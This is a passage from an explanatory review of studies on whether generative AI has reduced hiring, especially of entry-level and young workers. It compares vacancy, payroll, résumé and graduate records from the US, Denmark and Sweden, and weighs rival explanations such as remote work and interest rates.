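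However, the labels are predictions, and hiring can match them for reasons unrelated to AI. Microbiologists and clinical neuropsychologists have high augmentation scores, for example, but laboratories and hospitals may have needed more of them regardless of AI. Similarly, SUFE Academic Newsletter reports that the largest falls were in finance and technology, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider among the sectors most sensitive to interest rates.

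The skills listed in advertisements can partly separate the effect of AI from that of a weak job market. Vacancies in automation-prone occupations listed 7% fewer of the skills those jobs require, while vacancies in augmentation-prone occupations more often listed AI-related skills such as writing prompts. A weak job market is an unlikely explanation for the 7% fall, because Modestino and colleagues found that employers ask for more when they have plenty of applicants. We would expect such a fall if AI had taken over some of the tasks.

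The growth in augmentation-prone jobs is harder to interpret. AI may have made these workers more valuable. Or it may have replaced them in some tasks and lowered costs enough for their employers to expand, which would also raise vacancies and requests for AI skills. All five designs estimate a net effect on one group of occupations relative to another. None of them shows which tasks employers handed to AI or how customers responded to any savings.

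### Entry-level vacancies

Many people expect AI to reduce hiring of beginners first, because beginners often do the simple written work that chatbots do well. Liu and colleagues found larger losses in vacancies that required no advanced degree (18%) or no extensive experience (20%) than in vacancies overall (12%). But most jobs don't require an advanced degree, so the first category includes many that aren't entry-level, such as a bookkeeping job that requires 15 years' experience.

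Dodini and Smith reach a similar conclusion indirectly. In Lightcast's data, fewer than half of a firm's typical job advertisements explicitly ask for more than two years' experience, and very few firms require more than five. Any drop in online vacancies is therefore likely to affect newcomers heavily, whatever its cause, so such an effect would not show that AI has made employers less willing to hire them.

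The New York economists tested whether AI was replacing beginners in particular by comparing junior with senior vacancies in highly exposed occupations. If it were, junior vacancies should have fallen relative to senior ones after 2022. They report in Liberty Street Economics that the gap moved up and down without a trend, which agrees with what Iscenko and Curto Millet found.

The test covers fewer jobs than it seems to. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* explains that Lightcast classifies a vacancy as junior or senior only if the wording makes the level clear. If a phone company advertises for a "customer service agent" and hires school leavers, the vacancy counts as neither. Employers could have stopped hiring beginners for such jobs without affecting the New York result.

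Cerina and colleagues found that junior vacancies in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and its trend did not change at the release. A researcher who compared only the averages before and after the release would have missed this and attributed the difference to AI. The gap also disappeared once they allowed for how suitable each job had been for remote work beforehand.

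Remote work may have made beginners less worthwhile to hire, as SIEPR suggests. But controlling for remote work can also remove some of AI's effect, because the two affect mostly the same jobs. The timing makes remote work the better explanation here, since a gap that opened in 2021 can't be due to ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022.

Cerina and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the number of exposed vacancies to ChatGPT, but they regard the shift away from junior ones in the same data as already under way. They warn against interpreting a decline in entry-level vacancies as proof that AI favours experienced workers. AI could still have reduced junior and senior hiring together.

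The evidence is stronger for a separate loss of junior jobs from late 2025, after AI agents became able to complete long coding tasks by themselves. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* compares companies' vacancies in the months after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, with their average for July to September 2025. Junior vacancies, and vacancies that asked for no more than a year's experience, grew more slowly at companies with more work that agents could do. The link was weaker for senior vacancies. Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study is consistent with this, since most of the lost hires were for junior jobs with a lot of coding.

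Interest rates were falling in late 2025 and the pandemic boom was long over, so neither can explain this pattern as easily as it explains the declines of 2022. The baseline starts just after Lightcast widened its coverage in June 2025, which avoids most of the jump in its vacancy counts. But other companies were releasing coding agents around the same time, and the employers most exposed to them were not random. Software companies that had already planned to hire fewer beginners would show the same slowdown.

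## Do payroll and résumé records tell the same story?

When junior vacancies fall, employers are looking for fewer beginners, but researchers need employment records to find out whether fewer beginners have jobs.

### From vacancies to jobs

Vacancies differ from jobs because employers never fill some of the posts they advertise and fill others without advertising, for example by hiring a friend of an employee. A phone company may also retrain a customer service agent to supervise its chatbot, which creates new work without a vacancy.

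Employers can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, so vacancies change by a larger percentage than employment does. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and normally replaces the 30 who leave each year. If it cuts hiring by 10%, it takes on 27 people and ends the year with 97 staff. Vacancies have fallen by 10% and employment by 3%.

A cut in hiring, like a hiring freeze, shrinks the youngest group fastest, because that group loses workers who turn 26 as well as those who leave. If 30 of 100 workers aged 22 to 25 leave in a year and another 25 turn 26, employers must hire 55 to keep the group the same size. A 10% cut in that hiring leaves 94.5 young workers.

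### Young workers on the payroll

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The August 2026 update follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

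Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth, so the records show no general loss of jobs to AI.

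The gap among young workers comes from hiring. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did for less exposed jobs. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Dallas Fed, likewise attributes the fall in employment among under-25s to new entrants struggling to find work rather than to layoffs. This supports using vacancies as an early signal, because employers are adjusting at the stage where they advertise jobs.

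Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude in them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with employment growth in this age group, but employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster where augmenting use was more common. The pattern fits substitution for beginners and complementarity for experienced staff, though the "automating" and "augmenting" labels describe only conversations with a chatbot.

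Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to change pay, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Education, the pandemic and the choice of firms

The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The estimates use firms with records back to 2018. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

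| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| How common remote work is | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1* |
| All three | −8.0* |

Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Five other exposure scores give similar patterns.

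Adjusting for education halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is best at the written knowledge that people learn through formal education. But graduates may also have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

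The gap also moved before ChatGPT. Young workers in exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when less exposed employers such as restaurants were closed. They have since lost about 30 points. The 13 lost by November 2022 only undid the pandemic gain, but a simple return to normal would not explain the 17 lost afterwards. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that vacancies moved the opposite way in early 2020, falling most in exposed jobs. Employers kept their office staff and stopped looking for more, so studies using vacancies and studies using payrolls would start from very different baselines.

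The most serious objection is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, and the margin of error on the survey's estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, but disagree for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference, but ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, and young people may have found exposed jobs at firms outside the sample. In a different household survey, the Dallas Fed found that the employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell modestly, from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

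The vacancy studies also help check the size of the gap. Cerina and colleagues found an 8.6% fall in exposed vacancies. If employers hired 8.6% fewer beginners, and beginners left as often as before, the number of beginners could not fall by more than 8.6%. The ADP gap was already 15% in July 2025. The 20% fall that Liu and colleagues found in vacancies that don't require extensive experience would be large enough to produce that gap. So either employers cut beginners' jobs by much more than exposed jobs in general, or the ADP sample overstates the loss.

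Payroll and vacancy data also seem to conflict over seniority. The New York Fed's economists and Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly together, while the ADP records show employment falling only among young workers. Both findings can be true, because young workers depend on new hiring and older ones mostly have jobs already. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. They find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where people in exposed and unexposed jobs start work at more similar ages.

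Remote work remains a rival explanation to AI. According to The Daily Upside, New York Fed researchers attribute to remote work 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, or about 0.4 points of the increase from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. Cerina and colleagues found that the gap between junior and senior vacancies disappeared once they controlled for remote work, whereas most of the ADP gap survives the same kind of control. Another team had found that remote work explained much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in online profiles and vacancies. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that team's method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of juniors among new hires, so the choice of data probably matters more here than the choice of method.

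### Firms that advertise for a "GenAI integrator"

The ADP records don't identify employers, so they can't show whether firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025; revised May 2026) linked firms' AI use to their hiring of beginners by combining LinkedIn résumés of 65 million workers with nearly 200 million vacancies at about 281,000 American firms.

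Hosseini and Lichtinger searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", which picked out 603,152 vacancies. They then used a language model to select the 131,845 in which the employer wanted someone to build generative AI into its own work or run it there. They call these "GenAI integrator" vacancies and count any firm with at least one as an adopter. That gave 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the total, with about 16% of the jobs. As a check, they looked at how workers described their own jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms.

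Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to. The 9% fall remained in a comparison of juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm. Among juniors at adopters, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 log points relative to less exposed ones.

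As in the payroll data, the cause was less hiring, and juniors at adopters left less often than before. Vacancies fell at the same time, which suggests these firms wanted fewer juniors and did not merely fail to find them.

Juniors made up 41% of staff at firms that adopted AI, so losing 9% of them would cut the workforce by 3.7%. A rise of about 6% in senior staff would offset that loss. This may be one reason Liu and Webber found no lasting change in total vacancies at firms that adopted AI.

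The finding seems to conflict with research on people at work, where AI helps beginners most. In one study that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, AI assistance raised customer support agents' productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains for novices. They suggest that AI can help a beginner with each remaining task and still take away the simple tasks that made hiring beginners worthwhile. To test this, they matched 355,013 vacancies from 1,000 firms to O\*NET's tasks. At adopters, tasks more exposed to AI became rarer in junior vacancies after ChatGPT's release, though the estimate is only borderline significant. Senior vacancies showed no such change. Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior vacancies also did not move into junior ones, as they would have if AI were letting beginners do more advanced work.

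The timing is a weakness in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. They count a firm as an adopter for the whole period if it posted an integrator vacancy at any point up to March 2025. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such vacancy before 2023, so most adopters had not yet advertised for an integrator when their junior employment began to fall in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. The evidence for this is thin, and in the experiment mentioned earlier, employers who came to expect more automation did not change their hiring plans.

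They therefore also ran the comparison relative to the date of each firm's first integrator vacancy. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that vacancy, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence, but the data end in early 2025, so the eight-quarter figure comes only from the small minority of firms that had adopted by early 2023.

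Adopters also differ from other firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 elsewhere, and about half are in information or professional services, where hiring boomed and then slumped. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for different junior and senior trends in each industry. They also find no sign that junior employment at adopters responds more strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates. Neither check rules out that the firms keenest on AI within an industry had also hired too many juniors. Firms that use AI without advertising for an integrator bias the estimate the other way, towards zero.

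### Where graduates end up

Payrolls leave out people who were not hired, but records that follow graduates can include them. Dodini and Smith report, without giving figures, that Texas administrative records point to an effect of AI automation on the employment and earnings of recent college graduates, and that some current students have changed their studies in response. A follow-up by Smith (2026), *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, connects the weak market with lower demand for jobs whose tasks AI can do more efficiently than people. The effect in the Texas records is therefore in the same direction as the fall in Texas vacancies.

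Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates took soon after finishing, before generative AI spread. Graduates' later choices therefore can't have affected the scores. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment nationally fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates of the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that these sectors included retail and food service. Computing graduates also entered the job market during the technology slump, so AI may not account for the whole loss.

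Such moves affect how to interpret the 19% gap in the ADP records. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 had jobs in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. By June 2026 those occupations employed about six fewer, and the less exposed occupations employed about four more. A graduate who would have become a programmer but now works in a shop counts as both a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the comparison group. The gap therefore overstates how many young people are out of work because of AI, even if AI caused all of it.

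### Denmark and Sweden

FAI's *The Bottom Rung* recounts that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found AI use had no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and matched the answers to government records. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

Humlum and Vestergaard's result contradicts the idea that AI quickly lowers the value of people who already have jobs, but the American studies don't find such an effect either. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in work, so they would have missed graduates who failed to get a first job. Their result could therefore be true even if junior hiring fell.

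Lodefalk and colleagues, whose work Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise, combined Swedish vacancies with official employment records and found a smaller version of the American pattern. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly.
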